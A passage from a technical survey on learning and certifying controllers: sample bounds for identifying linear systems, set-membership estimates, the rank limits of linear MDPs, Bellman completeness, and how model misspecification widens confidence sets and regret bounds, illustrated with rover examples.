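Tsiamis and Pappas also prove an upper bound on the number of samples that is exponential in the controllability index, the number of steps the inputs and noise need to reach every direction of the state space. The index is 1 if they act on all variables directly, and n for a chain of n variables driven only at one end. The bound requires a lower limit on how strongly neighbouring variables affect each other. Without this limit, no finite number of samples is enough for all systems in the class.

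A controller doesn't always need the whole model, so a system that is hard to identify might still be easy to control. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues prove that this does not always help. For some classes of systems with fewer inputs than states, the number of samples needed to find any stabilising controller is exponential in n, and in online control the factor in front of √T can be too. They illustrate the problem with

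x₁′ = x₁ + αx₂ + w₁ and x₂′ = u + w₂.

An engineer can steer x₁ only through x₂ and has to know the sign of α to push x₂ in the right direction. If α = 0.01 and the inputs and noise have variance 1, estimating α to within half its size takes about 20,000 steps.

### Controlling from partial measurements

In the work above, the controller observes the whole state. *Finite-Data Performance Guarantees for the Output-Feedback Control of an Unknown System* (Boczar, Matni and Recht, 2019) extends Coarse-ID control to a system with one input and one noisy output that depends only on the last r inputs. The unknowns are the effects of an input on the output after one step, two steps and so on. With k experiments and measurement noise of variance σ², the gap to the optimal cost is of order √(σ²r/k).

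If the engineer assumes a memory r̃ shorter than the true memory r, the bound gains a term proportional to the norm of the omitted effects, and more data does not remove this term. For an effect that starts at 1 and fades by 10% per step, this norm is about 0.28 if the model keeps 20 steps and 0.012 if it keeps 50. The guarantee also requires the omitted effects to be smaller than a limit that depends on the optimal controller for the true system.

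A system with such a limited memory can't be unstable on its own. Zhang and colleagues identify systems that may be unstable while a controller that already stabilises them is running. From a single run of T steps, they obtain a gap of order √(ln T/T). They describe the gap as quadratic in the model error and attribute the same scaling to Dean and colleagues, whose theorem gives a gap that is linear in the error.

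### Bounded noise and set-membership estimates

Set-membership estimation builds a confidence set without probability when the noise has a known hard bound. If no coordinate of w ever exceeds w̄ in absolute value, each recorded transition rules out every pair (A, B) for which some coordinate of x′ − Ax − Bu does. The remaining pairs form a convex polytope that always contains the true system, so δ = 0, even if the noise has a nonzero mean or depends on the past.

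The size of this set depends on how often the noise comes close to its assumed limit. Suppose a tester applies the input u = 1 from x = 0 a thousand times to a system with one state variable, where x′ = b + w and w is uniform between −1 and 1. The values of b consistent with the data form an interval of average length 0.004, because some observations have noise close to 1 and others close to −1. Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 gives an interval of length 0.17. But if the noise actually stays between −0.1 and 0.1 and the tester still assumes a limit of 1, the set-membership interval never becomes shorter than 1.8. An ellipsoid based on the variance, such as Ziemann's, keeps shrinking in this case.

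A set-membership estimate can also reveal a false assumption. If no pair (A, B) is consistent with all the transitions, either the limit on the noise is wrong or the system isn't linear. An ellipsoid is never empty, so it can't reveal this. But one outlier beyond the assumed limit can exclude the true system without making the set empty. Each transition also adds 2n constraints, so the description of the polytope can become very long. Engineers can replace the polytope with a larger, simpler set that still contains the true system if the polytope does.

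### Stability is not a limit on the state

If the true system is linear and the error bounds are valid, Coarse-ID control certifies that the system is stable and that its average cost is below a computed number, but this doesn't keep the state within a given range. In the three-variable example, the optimal controller allows large deviations because Q is small compared with R, and each variable has a long-run standard deviation of about 3.9. If the machine runs on a track whose edge is 10 units from the centre, each variable is beyond the edge about 1% of the time. With normal noise, the state eventually crosses any fixed limit under every controller.

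When the noise is bounded by w̄, the sum of the norms of the responses Φ_x(k) limits how large the state can get, and an engineer can include this limit as a constraint in System Level Synthesis. Dean and colleagues cite follow-up work that uses a norm of this kind to enforce limits on states and inputs.

As Dean and colleagues point out, the loop argument does not require the model error to be linear, or even to be the same function at every step. It therefore also covers a nonlinear system whose mean next state always differs from Âx + B̂u by at most ε_A‖x‖ + ε_B‖u‖. But the regression that supplies ε_A and ε_B is valid only if the system is linear.

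Suppose the true dynamics in the example change beyond the edge of the track, where the ground falls away. A given variable ends beyond 10 in only about 0.5% of the six-step experiments, so sixty experiments will most likely include no such case. The estimates and their error bounds are then the same as for a system that is linear everywhere, but the deployed controller would take that variable past the edge about once every hundred steps.

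## How much the linearity assumptions exclude

Every guarantee so far assumes realizability, so its usefulness depends on how many real systems fit the assumed class. For linear MDPs, we can work out much of this with simple linear algebra, without collecting data. A machine that moves accurately through space fits only if d is about as large as the number of places it can reach.

### The rank of the transition table

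In both linear and low-rank MDPs, each row of the transition matrix P is the next-state distribution of one state-action pair, and at most d rows are linearly independent. In a deterministic system, each row has a 1 in the column of the next state and 0s elsewhere, so rows with their 1s in different columns are linearly independent. A deterministic system whose transitions reach N distinct states therefore needs d ≥ N.

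A rover in a corridor of 1,000 cells can move one cell left, move one cell right or stay. Its moves reach every cell, so a linear MDP needs at least 1,000 features. The tabular representation, with one coordinate per state-action pair, uses 3,000. No choice of φ, even one learned from data, can save more than a factor of three, because the rank of P does not depend on φ.

A linear model can need a large d even when transitions are noisy. Suppose there are N non-overlapping sets of next states, and each set has a state-action pair that leads into it with probability above ½. The probabilities with which these pairs lead into these sets form an N × N table. Each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the other entries in its row, so the table has rank N. But the table is also the product of the N feature vectors and the values of μ on the N sets, so its rank is at most d. Therefore d is at least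 N. For example, if a rover works on a site of one square kilometre divided into one-metre squares, and is more likely than not to remain in its square when told to stay, d must be at least a million.

Approximate linearity does not help much either. If P is within total variation distance ζ of a linear kernel, the same argument works as long as the N probabilities exceed ½ + ζ. In the corridor these probabilities equal 1, so every linear model of it with fewer than 1,000 features has a misspecification level ζ of at least ½.

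These bounds apply to linear and low-rank MDPs, but not to the other families. A linear mixture model can describe a rover with slipping wheels in a corridor using two known kernels, one in which the rover carries out every command and one in which it stays put. A linear dynamical system restricts only the mean of the next state, so it allows precise motion.

### Features on a hyperplane

Each row of P sums to 1. As Jin and colleagues point out, this means that φ(s, a)·μ(𝒮) = 1 for every state-action pair, so all feature vectors lie on one hyperplane that does not pass through the origin. No feature vector can be zero, and φ cannot occur together with 2φ or −φ.

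A designer can check this condition without transition data by looking for a vector v with φ(s, a)·v = 1 at all state-action pairs. If there is none, no linear MDP has these features. Scaling every feature vector to length 1, a common preprocessing step, usually destroys the property. For example, two-dimensional feature vectors must all lie on one line to satisfy the condition, and three different unit vectors never do. Adding a constant feature equal to 1 always restores the property. However, passing the check guarantees only that the features fit some linear MDP, which may be the trivial one where the next state has the same distribution whatever the rover does.

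### Why value-based assumptions lead back to linear transitions

A learner that only needs action values might hope to assume less about transitions. One could require only that Bellman backups preserve linearity: if Q is linear in φ, then so is

(T^π Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Q(s′, π(s′))]

for every policy π. Jin and colleagues prove that this requirement already forces the transitions to be linear, provided that there are finitely many states and every state has two actions with different feature vectors. The proof has four steps:

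1. Pick a state x and two actions a and b with φ(x, a) ≠ φ(x, b). Choose w so that w·(φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)) = 1, and let Q = φ·w.
2. Take two policies that agree everywhere except in x, where one chooses a and the other b.
3. Subtract the two backups of Q. The rewards cancel, and so do the contributions of all next states other than x. What remains, at each state-action pair, is the probability of moving to x.
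4. Both backups are linear in φ, so their difference is too. The probability of moving to x is therefore φ·μ(x) for some vector μ(x), and the same holds for every other state.

The two policies in step 2 could be a neural-network controller before and after an update that changes one decision. An engineer who wants exact linear backups for all such controllers is therefore assuming a linear MDP, with the rank it requires. To assume less, the engineer has to restrict the policies or the functions, as the proof for LSVI-UCB does.

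### Weaker assumptions and what separates them

Researchers have studied three weaker assumptions. The table lists what each requires and whether it still supports a confidence set of transition kernels.

| Assumption | What must be linear in φ | Learning a good policy | Confidence set of kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | The rewards, and the expectation of every function of the next state | Efficient in data and computation | Yes, though it is narrow only for functions that the radius covers |
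| Linear Bellman completeness | The rewards, and the expectation of max over a′ of φ(s′, a′)·θ, for every θ | Efficient in data, and in computation for special cases | Yes, but it constrains only these expectations |
| Linear action values for all policies | Q^π for every policy π, under one reward function | Efficient in data, and in computation if transitions are deterministic | Only for a reduced system that skips some states |
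| Linear optimal values | Q* under one reward function | Exponentially many samples in the worst case | No |

A linear MDP satisfies all of these assumptions, and each of the middle two implies that the optimal values are linear. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* that neither of the middle two implies the other.

A corridor example shows that the action values of every policy, and the optimal backup of every linear function, can be linear in far fewer features than a linear MDP needs. A rover starts in the middle of the corridor, with 500 cells on either side, and has 501 steps. It earns a reward only by going right at every step or left at every step. Let φ be (1, 0) if the rover has gone right at every step so far and does so again, (0, 1) if it has gone left at every step so far and does so again, and (0, 0)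 otherwise. The action values and the backups are linear in these two features at all cells the rover could have reached, while a linear MDP would need about a thousand features.

The two features are enough to maximise this reward, but they carry almost no information about transitions. Suppose that in a second corridor, staying in the third cell to the right drops the rover into a shaft. Staying there earns nothing in either corridor, so the features, the weights and the values of all policies are the same in both, and no confidence set for the weights can reveal the shaft.

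Completeness can hold even when some policies have nonlinear values. For example, a rover drives through tunnel A or tunnel B and has only one possible action until the last step, when it can brake for a reward of 1 or not brake for a reward of 0. The single feature is 1 before the last step, then 1 for braking and 0 for not braking. Taking the maximum over the last action gives the same value in both tunnels, so the optimal backup is linear. But a policy that brakes only in tunnel A has value 1 there and 0 in tunnel B, while the feature is the same in both. The best linear fit gives ½ for each tunnel, which is a serious error if the rover must brake to avoid a collision.

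The reverse case has a chain of states with no rewards and two actions that both lead to the next state, with features +1 and −1. Every policy has value 0, which is linear. But if the weight at the next step is 1, the next state's maximum value is 1 and the backup is 1 for both actions. A linear function must give them opposite values, so the best approximation is 0 and the error is 1. (These features also fail the hyperplane test.)

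Optimal values can be linear even when completeness fails and some policies have nonlinear values. The tunnel example shows this once its features are changed so that braking in A has the feature vector (1, 0), braking in B has (0, 1), and not braking has (0, 0). The optimal values are still linear, but the weights (1, 0) now give a value of 1 at the end of tunnel A and 0 at the end of B, and no weight on the earlier feature reproduces this difference. Completeness therefore fails, and so does linearity for the policy that brakes only in A.

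The change only made the features more detailed. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, call this lack of monotonicity a major drawback of completeness, because a designer cannot easily tell which features to leave out of a very large set. Adding features preserves the linearity of all policies' action values. It also keeps a linear MDP linear, as Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2023) point out in *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles*. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where only k of d candidate features matter, and the number of episodes it needs grows with the logarithm of d. A designer can therefore include many candidates without needing many more episodes, but the rank argument still requires k to be at least the rank of P.

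### What a verifier can still compute

Under completeness, regression gives valid intervals for functions of the form max over a of φ(s, a)·θ. The backward recursion for L_h from the section on linear MDPs subtracts a bonus at each step, so its functions do not have this form. Zanette and colleagues warn that errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon. Their algorithm, ELEANOR, avoids bonuses by choosing the weights for all steps jointly, each within its own ellipsoid, to maximise the predicted value of the starting state.

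This gives an upper bound on the best achievable value. If the reward is 1 for having entered an unsafe state by the last step, and this reward is linear in φ, the result bounds the failure probability of every policy at once. But the bound is valid only if the optimiser finds the true maximum, and no efficient way to do that is known in general. Completeness does not give a bound for one particular policy, as the tunnel example shows.

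*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the exponential worst case for linear optimal values, described in the first section, remains even if the learner can query a simulator at any state. If the best action in each state beats the others by a fixed margin, a polynomial number of such queries is enough, but learning from ordinary episodes can still take exponentially many samples. The paper's algorithm also needs this margin, and it must be able to return to earlier states in an episode, as a player does by loading a saved game, which is possible in a simulator but not with a physical rover.

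### Skipping the states where actions do not matter

Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly $q^{\pi}$-Realizable MDPs*, define the range of a state as the largest difference that the choice of action there can make to the action value, over all policies. They prove that if all policies have linear action values and every state has a range of at least α, the transitions and rewards are linear in φ. An MDP in which all policies have linear action values can therefore fail to be a linear MDP only if some states have a small range.

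Suppose a rover reaches a boulder and can pass it on the left or the right for the same total reward. The two actions can then have the same feature vector even though they lead to different places, which a linear MDP does not allow. If the rover always goes left, the boulder is no longer a decision point, so one can replace each transition to it with a transition to the place beyond it on the left, adding up the rewards along the way. Doing this for all low-range states gives a linear MDP.

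The learner does not know the ranges in advance, so the algorithm of Weisz and colleagues guesses which states to skip, runs a version of ELEANOR on the reduced system and corrects the guess when the data contradict it. It finds a near-optimal policy in a polynomial number of episodes, but nobody has shown how to run it in polynomial time.

Taking an arbitrary action in states with a range below α loses at most α per step, so limiting the loss over twenty steps to 0.1 requires α = 0.005. But the bound on the length of the weight vectors grows like 1/α, which is a factor of 200 here, and the penalty term in the confidence radius grows with it.

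A confidence set for the reduced system contains multi-step transitions under the fixed actions. It does not cover policies that act differently in the skipped states, and it leaves out the states the rover passes through while skipping. These omissions matter little if the reward is the probability of staying safe, since a state then has a small range only if the action chosen there hardly affects safety. They can matter a lot with a task reward. Once the rover has delivered its last sample, no action affects the reward, so the reduction skips all later states, including those at the edge of a crater.

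Skipping also helps with fixed datasets. In the two-state chain at the end of the section on low-rank models, evaluating a policy with linear values took exponentially many isolated transitions. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) uses skipping to show that whole trajectories remove this obstacle if the data also satisfy a concentrability condition.

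Ke and colleagues give the first computationally efficient online algorithm for deterministic transitions under this assumption. Its regret over T episodes is Õ(√(d²H⁶T)). With d = 10 and H = 20, the bound on average regret per episode falls to 1 after about 6 × 10⁹ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. When transitions are deterministic, a linear MDP needs a feature for every reachable state, so a value-based assumption may be the only one that holds with small d.

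### Systems that do fit

The terrain example fits as long as the state does not include the rover's position. If it did, driving on sand would have to lead to the same distribution of positions wherever the rover started.

Block MDPs are another favourable case. Each observation, such as a camera image, belongs to exactly one hidden state, and the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the action. With Z hidden states, the rank is at most Z, even if there are infinitely many possible images. In the corridor with a camera, d = 1,000 is enough. The bound is still large when there are many hidden states.

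Low rank can also appear over longer periods. *Shift Before You Learn* (2025) states that there is no reason to expect a transition kernel to have low rank, but shows that its powers may be approximately low-rank. Suppose the rover in a ring of 1,000 cells moves left, moves right or stays with equal probability. The one-step table has full rank, but the 100-step table has only about 118 singular values above 1% of the largest, because the rover's starting cell matters less over time. This depends on the policy. If the rover always stays where it is, its starting cell still determines its position after 100 steps, and the 100-step table is no closer to low rank than the one-step table.

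The most general favourable case is normal noise. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Free Lunch from the Noise*, show that the model s′ = f(s, a) + ε, with normal noise of standard deviation σ in each of D coordinates, is exactly a linear MDP for any function f, provided that φ may have infinitely many entries. The transition density is

(2πσ²)^{−D/2} · exp(−‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²/(2σ²)).

The exponential is the squared-exponential kernel with length-scale σ, evaluated at f(s, a) and s′. It is therefore an inner product of a feature vector of f(s, a), which serves as φ(s, a), and a feature vector of s′, which serves as μ(s′) up to the constant. The cart from the previous section is a linear MDP with these features, though it was not one with features (1, x). The same construction works for Laplace and Cauchy noise.

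The number of features that matter is finite but can be very large. On a ring-shaped track 100 noise widths long, where the rover can aim for any point, about 97 singular values of the transition kernel exceed 1% of the largest. With four such coordinates, about 27 million do. This number grows without limit as the noise shrinks, consistent with the rank argument for deterministic systems.

These features depend on f, which is unknown, so the designer cannot write them down in advance. Learning takes as much data as the regression for f, as in the section on kernel models, and a confidence set has to describe f. The features help with planning, because once the learner has fixed a candidate f, the action values of all policies are linear in known features. The learner can then compute a good policy by working backwards from the last step. The analysis of LC³, the algorithm of Kakade and colleagues,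 assumes a subroutine for this computation. Ren and colleagues draw f from a Bayesian posterior, so their method does not produce a confidence set that a verifier could use.

### What measurements on benchmarks show

The available measurements of rank in standard benchmarks are of action values, not transitions. *Uncertainty-aware Low-Rank Q-Matrix Estimation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained three common deep reinforcement learning algorithms on robot-control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and tabulated the learned action values, with a row for each sampled state and a column for each sampled action. For one of the algorithms, DDPG, it examined 10,000 such tables on four tasks after a million training steps. Most had an approximate rank of two to three times the number of action dimensions, or 12 to 18 for a robot with six motors. The rank fell during training for all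 three algorithms but had no clear relation to reward.

These numbers describe what a neural network learned, which may be simpler than the true action values. Even when the true action values have low rank, the transitions can have high rank. *Overcoming the Long Horizon Barrier for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constructs a system with m states in which a different action for each state keeps the system in place, and all other actions send it to a common end state. The transition table has rank at least m. Yet for every policy within ε of the optimum, the table of action values at each step before the last has rank at most 1 + ⌊ε²(m + 1)²⌋, which is 2 for m = 100 and ε = 0.01.

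*ADARL* (2025) cites work by Tiwari and colleagues that solves MuJoCo tasks using a representation of dimension 2k + 1, where k is the number of action dimensions, which would be 13 for the robot with six motors. But this is the dimension of a curved surface, and the rank of the transition table can be far larger. For example, the corridor is one-dimensional, but its transition table has rank 1,000.

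For many benchmarks, the rank argument makes it unnecessary to measure the transitions. Ke and colleagues note that in the classic control tasks CartPole and Acrobot, and in MuJoCo, the randomness comes mainly from the starting state. Atari games are also deterministic unless the experimenter makes actions repeat at random. CartPole's state consists of four numbers, so a linear model that has to distinguish 100 values of each may need up to 10⁸ features.

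The near-absence of noise also affects the representation of Ren and colleagues, which assumes normal noise in the transitions. They report that their method clearly outperformed the best existing algorithms on MuJoCo tasks. Because the simulator has little or none of this noise, the result is evidence of good control but not of a correct transition kernel. Every kernel in a confidence set built on that noise model would be at total variation distance 1 from a deterministic simulator.

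## What model error does to the confidence set

Few real systems belong exactly to a class with a small d, so a designer needs to know how large the errors of a nearly correct model can be. When the misspecification level ζ is small, some kernel in the class is within a small total variation distance of the true one. But regression on real data doesn't find that kernel, and the errors of the one it does find can be several times larger.

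### How the error enters the regression

Suppose the recorded outcomes satisfy

yᵢ = φᵢ·θ + bᵢ + ηᵢ, with |bᵢ| ≤ ζ,

where θ belongs to the nearest linear model, bᵢ is the deviation of the true average from that model, and ηᵢ is noise as before. Substituting this into the ridge formula adds one term to the prediction error at a feature vector φ, namely φᵀΛ⁻¹Σφᵢbᵢ. Its size is at most

ζ Σ|φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ| ≤ ζ√(n Σ(φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ)²) ≤ ζ√(n·φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

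The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because Σ(φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ)² equals φᵀΛ⁻¹(Σφᵢφᵢᵀ)Λ⁻¹φ, and Σφᵢφᵢᵀ is Λ without the ridge penalty. The deviations may follow any pattern, even one an adversary chooses.

The width √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) shrinks like 1/√n in directions the data keep exploring. The noise term multiplies this width by a radius that hardly grows, so it shrinks too. The bias multiplies the width by √n, which cancels the shrinkage. The values φᵢᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ sum to at most d over the data, so their average is at most d/n, and the bias at a typical logged point is at most about ζ√d. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) extends this to every point with a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz. For any finite set of feature vectors that spans all d dimensions, the theorem shows that the samples can be distributed so that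 φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is at most d/n for every φ in the set.

In the rover's balanced plan of 500 transmissions per channel, with ζ = 0.05, the bound at (0.7, 0.3) is 0.05 × √(1,000 × 0.58/501), or about 0.054. The true success probability at that position may differ from the linear model by another 0.05. The total stays at about 0.104 however long the testing continues.

Suppose the two channels interfere with each other. Alone they succeed in 92% and 73% of trials, so the regression predicts about 0.863 at (0.7, 0.3), but the true probability there is 0.763. A linear model with reliabilities 0.87 and 0.68 is within 0.05 of the truth at all three positions. After 500 trials per channel, the uncorrected interval runs from 0.74 to 0.98 and still contains 0.763. After about 800 trials per channel it no longer does, and further trials narrow the interval around the wrong value, to between 0.83 and 0.89 after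 10,000 trials per channel and to 0.863 ± 0.003 after a million.

A better estimator would not help, because the single-channel data would look exactly the same if the channels reinforced each other instead and the probability at (0.7, 0.3) were 0.963. So any estimate from those data is off by at least 0.10 in one of the two systems.

The error is larger when the prediction extrapolates. Suppose the rover tests only at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the designer wants a prediction for the first channel alone. Since (1, 0) = 3 × (0.6, 0.4) − 2 × (0.4, 0.6), deviations of 0.05 with opposite signs at the two test positions shift the prediction by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The factor 5 is the largest value a linear function can reach at (1, 0) if it stays between −1 and 1 at the test positions. Lattimore and colleagues use such a ratio to measure how much the features and test points amplify model error.

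### Widening the set

If the designer knows ζ, the ellipsoid can be repaired by adding ζ√n to its radius, because the length of Σφᵢbᵢ in the norm ‖·‖_Λ⁻¹ is at most ζ√n. Dasarathy, Gattani and Jain (2026), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions*, prove this for a linear bandit, a one-step problem in which the average reward of each action is linear in its features. They point out that bounding the deviations one at a time, and then adding up the bounds, costs an extra factor of about the square root of the dimension. The half-width at φ becomes

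(β + ζ√n)·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) + ζ,

where the last ζ allows for the deviation at φ itself. For the rover at (0.7, 0.3), this raises the half-width after 1,000 transmissions from 0.12 to about 0.225. The correction ζ√n overtakes β after about (β/ζ)² observations. This is about 5,700 for ζ = 0.05 and about 20 million for ζ = 0.001, and beyond that point additional data bring little improvement.

A designer who has the log can often get a tighter bound by computing ζ Σ|φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ| without the Cauchy–Schwarz step. If the rover had sent 990 messages on the first channel and 10 on the second, the direct sum would bound the bias at (0.7, 0.3) by 0.049, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound would be 0.147.

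The soundness argument needs a second repair because even a valid ellipsoid for θ contains only linear models, and the true kernel isn't linear. The confidence set has to include every kernel within total variation distance ζ of a linear kernel whose θ lies in the ellipsoid. By the simulation lemma, enlarging the set this way can lower a policy's robust value by up to Hζ. For H = 20 steps and ζ = 0.05, that is the whole range from 0 to 1.

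Both errors enter the backward recursion L_h from the section on linear MDPs at each step. In that section's terrain example, the data come from drives on pure sand, gravel and rock, and a mixed route's weights on these terrains add up to 1, so the bias is at most ζ. The route's own deviation adds at most another ζ, so the bound loses up to 40ζ over twenty steps. Keeping this loss to at most 0.1 requires ζ ≤ 0.0025, however many drives there are.

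### Regret when a linear MDP is only approximately linear

Jin and colleagues analyse LSVI-UCB for systems whose kernels are within total variation distance ζ of a linear one, and whose rewards are within ζ of linear. Since the regression targets are values between 0 and H, a kernel error of ζ shifts the average target by up to Hζ. In episode k, they set the multiplier of the bonus to

β_k = c·(d√ι + ζ√(kd))·H,

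where c is an unspecified constant and ι is a logarithm. The second term is the bias correction, with the extra √d that Dasarathy and colleagues avoid. With this bonus, the regret over T = KH steps is at most of order

√(d³H³T) + ζdHT,

up to logarithms. With evenly spread data the width √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is about √(d/k), so the bias part of the bonus settles at about ζdH. Over the H steps of an episode it costs about ζdH², and this shortfall never shrinks.

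With d = 10 and H = 20, the bound on the extra shortfall is 4,000ζ per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. The total reward in an episode is at most 20, so the bound is trivial once ζ reaches 0.005. Keeping the bound to at most 1 requires ζ ≤ 0.00025.

The enlarged bonus covers the bias from the recorded data but not the deviation at the point where the algorithm predicts. Jin and colleagues therefore prove only that Q_h is at least the best achievable future reward minus 4H(H + 1 − h)ζ. At the first step of a twenty-step episode, this allowance is 1,600ζ. The regret analysis absorbs the allowance into the term ζdHT, but anyone who uses Q_h as an upper limit on achievable value, for instance on the chance of reaching an unsafe state, has to add the allowance to Q_h.

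### The dispute over small errors

Du, Kakade and colleagues proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) that small errors can make learning exponentially hard, even though an extra shortfall proportional to ζ seems mild.

Their hard case is a binary tree. The system starts at the root, each of two actions leads to a different branch, and after H levels exactly one of the 2^{H−1} leaves pays a reward of 1. Finding that leaf means trying them one by one. The features don't help, because in high dimensions there are enormous numbers of unit vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Du and colleagues give each state such a vector as its feature. At every level, a weight vector equal to the feature of the one state that leads to the reward predicts about 1 there and nearly 0 elsewhere. The linear model is accurate to within ζ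 at every state, and yet the value at any wrong state contains no hint of where the right one is. Every algorithm that finds a policy within ½ of the best with probability 0.9 needs a number of episodes of at least order

min{S, 2^H, exp(dζ²/16)}.

The bound holds even if the learner knows all the transitions and must learn only the reward. Nearly any random choice of features gives a hard case.

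The same tree is hard for a verifier if the leaf holds a crater instead of a reward. A single run is enough to check one fixed policy, because nothing in the tree is random. But to be sure that no policy can reach the crater, the verifier must visit nearly every leaf.

Lattimore and colleagues extended the argument to one-step problems. They also showed that with noise-free measurements of about 4d ln ln d + 16 well-chosen actions, least squares predicts the reward of every action to within ζ(1 + √(2d)). That is about 50 tests and an error of 5.5ζ for d = 10, or 7,700 tests and 46ζ for d = 1,000. Much greater accuracy can require far more tests. For d = 1,000, some feature sets require more than 10¹³ tests on average to find an action within 2ζ of the best. For d = 10, the same lower bound is less than one test, so it is uninformative.

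The two papers are consistent, and Du and colleagues cite the reply as evidence that their threshold is tight. For ζ = 0.05 and H = 20, their lower bound reaches 2²⁰ only with about 89,000 features. At that dimension ζ√d is about 15, while the total reward is at most 1, so the guarantee of Lattimore and colleagues is vacuous where the lower bound applies.

The results also differ in what they require to be nearly linear:

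| Result | What is within ζ of linear | How the learner gets data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The action values of all policies, or each single transition probability | Any way, even with known transitions | Exponentially many episodes if ζ is of order √(H/d) or more |
| Lattimore and colleagues | The action values of all policies | A simulator that can start from any state-action pair | Shortfall of order ζ√d/(1 − γ)², where 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon |
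| Jin and colleagues | The rewards, and the kernel in total variation | Ordinary episodes | Extra shortfall of order ζdH² per episode |
| Weisz and colleagues | The action values of all policies | Ordinary episodes | Polynomially many episodes if ζ is small enough, but no efficient algorithm |

Du and colleagues call their condition on the transitions weak because it bounds the error in each probability separately. A table of zeros meets it at ζ = 0.05 whenever no next state has a probability above 5%. Total variation adds up these small errors. By the rank argument of the previous section, every linear kernel with fewer than 2^{H−1} features is at least ½ away from the tree in total variation, so the bound of Jin and colleagues is vacuous for the tree as well.

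The factor √d comes from requiring accuracy at every point. Lattimore and colleagues note that if new points come from the same distribution as the data, the average squared error is only of order d/n + ζ², with no d multiplying ζ². If a rover drives where its testers drove, the model's errors should be about ζ on average, but a planner that searches for the best-looking route tends to pick points where the errors are large and make the route look better than it is.

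Planning over many steps amplifies the error further. With d = 10 and an effective horizon of 20, the shortfall of order ζ√d/(1 − γ)² is about 1,265ζ, ignoring constants, so it stays below 1 only if ζ is under 0.0008. Lattimore and colleagues believe that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² cannot be improved.

### Inherent Bellman error

Value-based algorithms can tolerate a large ζ if the errors cancel in the functions they actually use. The inherent Bellman error measures this. Take any weight vector θ′ for the next step, compute the exact backup of its value function at every state-action pair, and find the linear function that comes closest. The inherent Bellman error is the largest gap that remains for the worst θ′:

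sup over θ′ of inf over θ of sup over (s, a) of |r(s, a) + E[max over a′ of φ(s′, a′)·θ′] − φ(s, a)·θ|.

The inherent Bellman error is zero exactly when linear Bellman completeness holds. Weisz and colleagues point out that in an approximately linear MDP it scales with the misspecification ζ. For value functions between 0 and H, the reward contributes at most ζ to the error and the transitions at most Hζ.

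A small inherent Bellman error does not imply that some linear kernel is close to the true one. The two-feature corridor in the previous section has zero inherent Bellman error, but no linear kernel with two features is close to its true kernel. A safety property is a different reward function from the task reward, so the inherent Bellman error has to be small for that function too.

With a fixed dataset, the inherent Bellman error causes a larger loss than these linear bounds suggest. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm that competes with every policy the data cover well, with a loss that grows with the square root of the error, and proves that no algorithm can improve on the square root. An error of 10⁻⁴ thus leads to a loss of order 10⁻², before any factors for dimension and horizon. In all the online results in the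 table, the loss grows in proportion to the error, so a designer who can't collect new data needs a much more accurate model for the same guarantee.

### Whether data can reveal ζ

Every correction above requires a number for ζ. Data can show that ζ is large. Under a linear model, the rover's success probability at (0.7, 0.3) must equal 0.7 times that of the first channel plus 0.3 times that of the second. Suppose testers make 10,000 transmissions at each of the three positions and observe success rates of 0.92, 0.73 and 0.763. The third rate is 0.10 below the value the linear model predicts from the other two. With Hoeffding intervals at δ = 0.05, shared among the three positions, sampling error can explain at most 0.031 of this gap. The remaining 0.069 must come from deviations from the linear model at the three positions, whose weights 0.7, 0.3 and 1 add up to 2, so ζ is at least 0.034.

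No such test gives an upper bound, because a perfect fit at the tested positions does not rule out a large deviation elsewhere. The same is true of the unknown norm in kernel models.

Residual checks can also miss deviations in areas the rover has covered. Suppose it never transmits twice from the same position, and the true success probability at each position is 0.05 above or below the linear prediction, as if decided by a fair coin toss. Averaged over the coin tosses, each transmission succeeds with exactly the predicted probability, so the log looks like that of a perfectly linear system. The testers can detect only deviations that follow a pattern they check for, such as a lower success rate on north-facing slopes, or that show up in repeated trials at one position.

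Lattimore and colleagues analyse a linear bandit algorithm that doesn't use ζ. It tests actions according to a near-optimal design, discards those that look clearly worse than the best, doubles the number of tests and repeats. With k actions and n rounds, its regret is at most of order √(dn ln(nk)) + ζn√d·ln n, and knowing ζ would remove only the ln n factor in the second term. The problem is harder when the available actions change from round to round. For that case they give a counterexample to the standard LinUCB algorithm and a fix that requires knowing ζ, and they leave open whether an algorithm can succeed without knowing it.

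In *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) study how to find every option within a margin ε of the best, as a drug developer might when choosing compounds for further trials. They bound the expected number of samples when the linear model is wrong and analyse how prior knowledge of the misspecification changes that bound.

These results don't carry over to certificates. An algorithm can have low regret without being given ζ because regret depends only on how good its actions are. The elimination algorithm may discard the best action, but it then keeps one that is worse by at most order ζ√d, and nobody needs to compute that gap. A safety bound has to be computed before deployment, and if it leaves out a term for ζ, it is wrong by an unknown amount.

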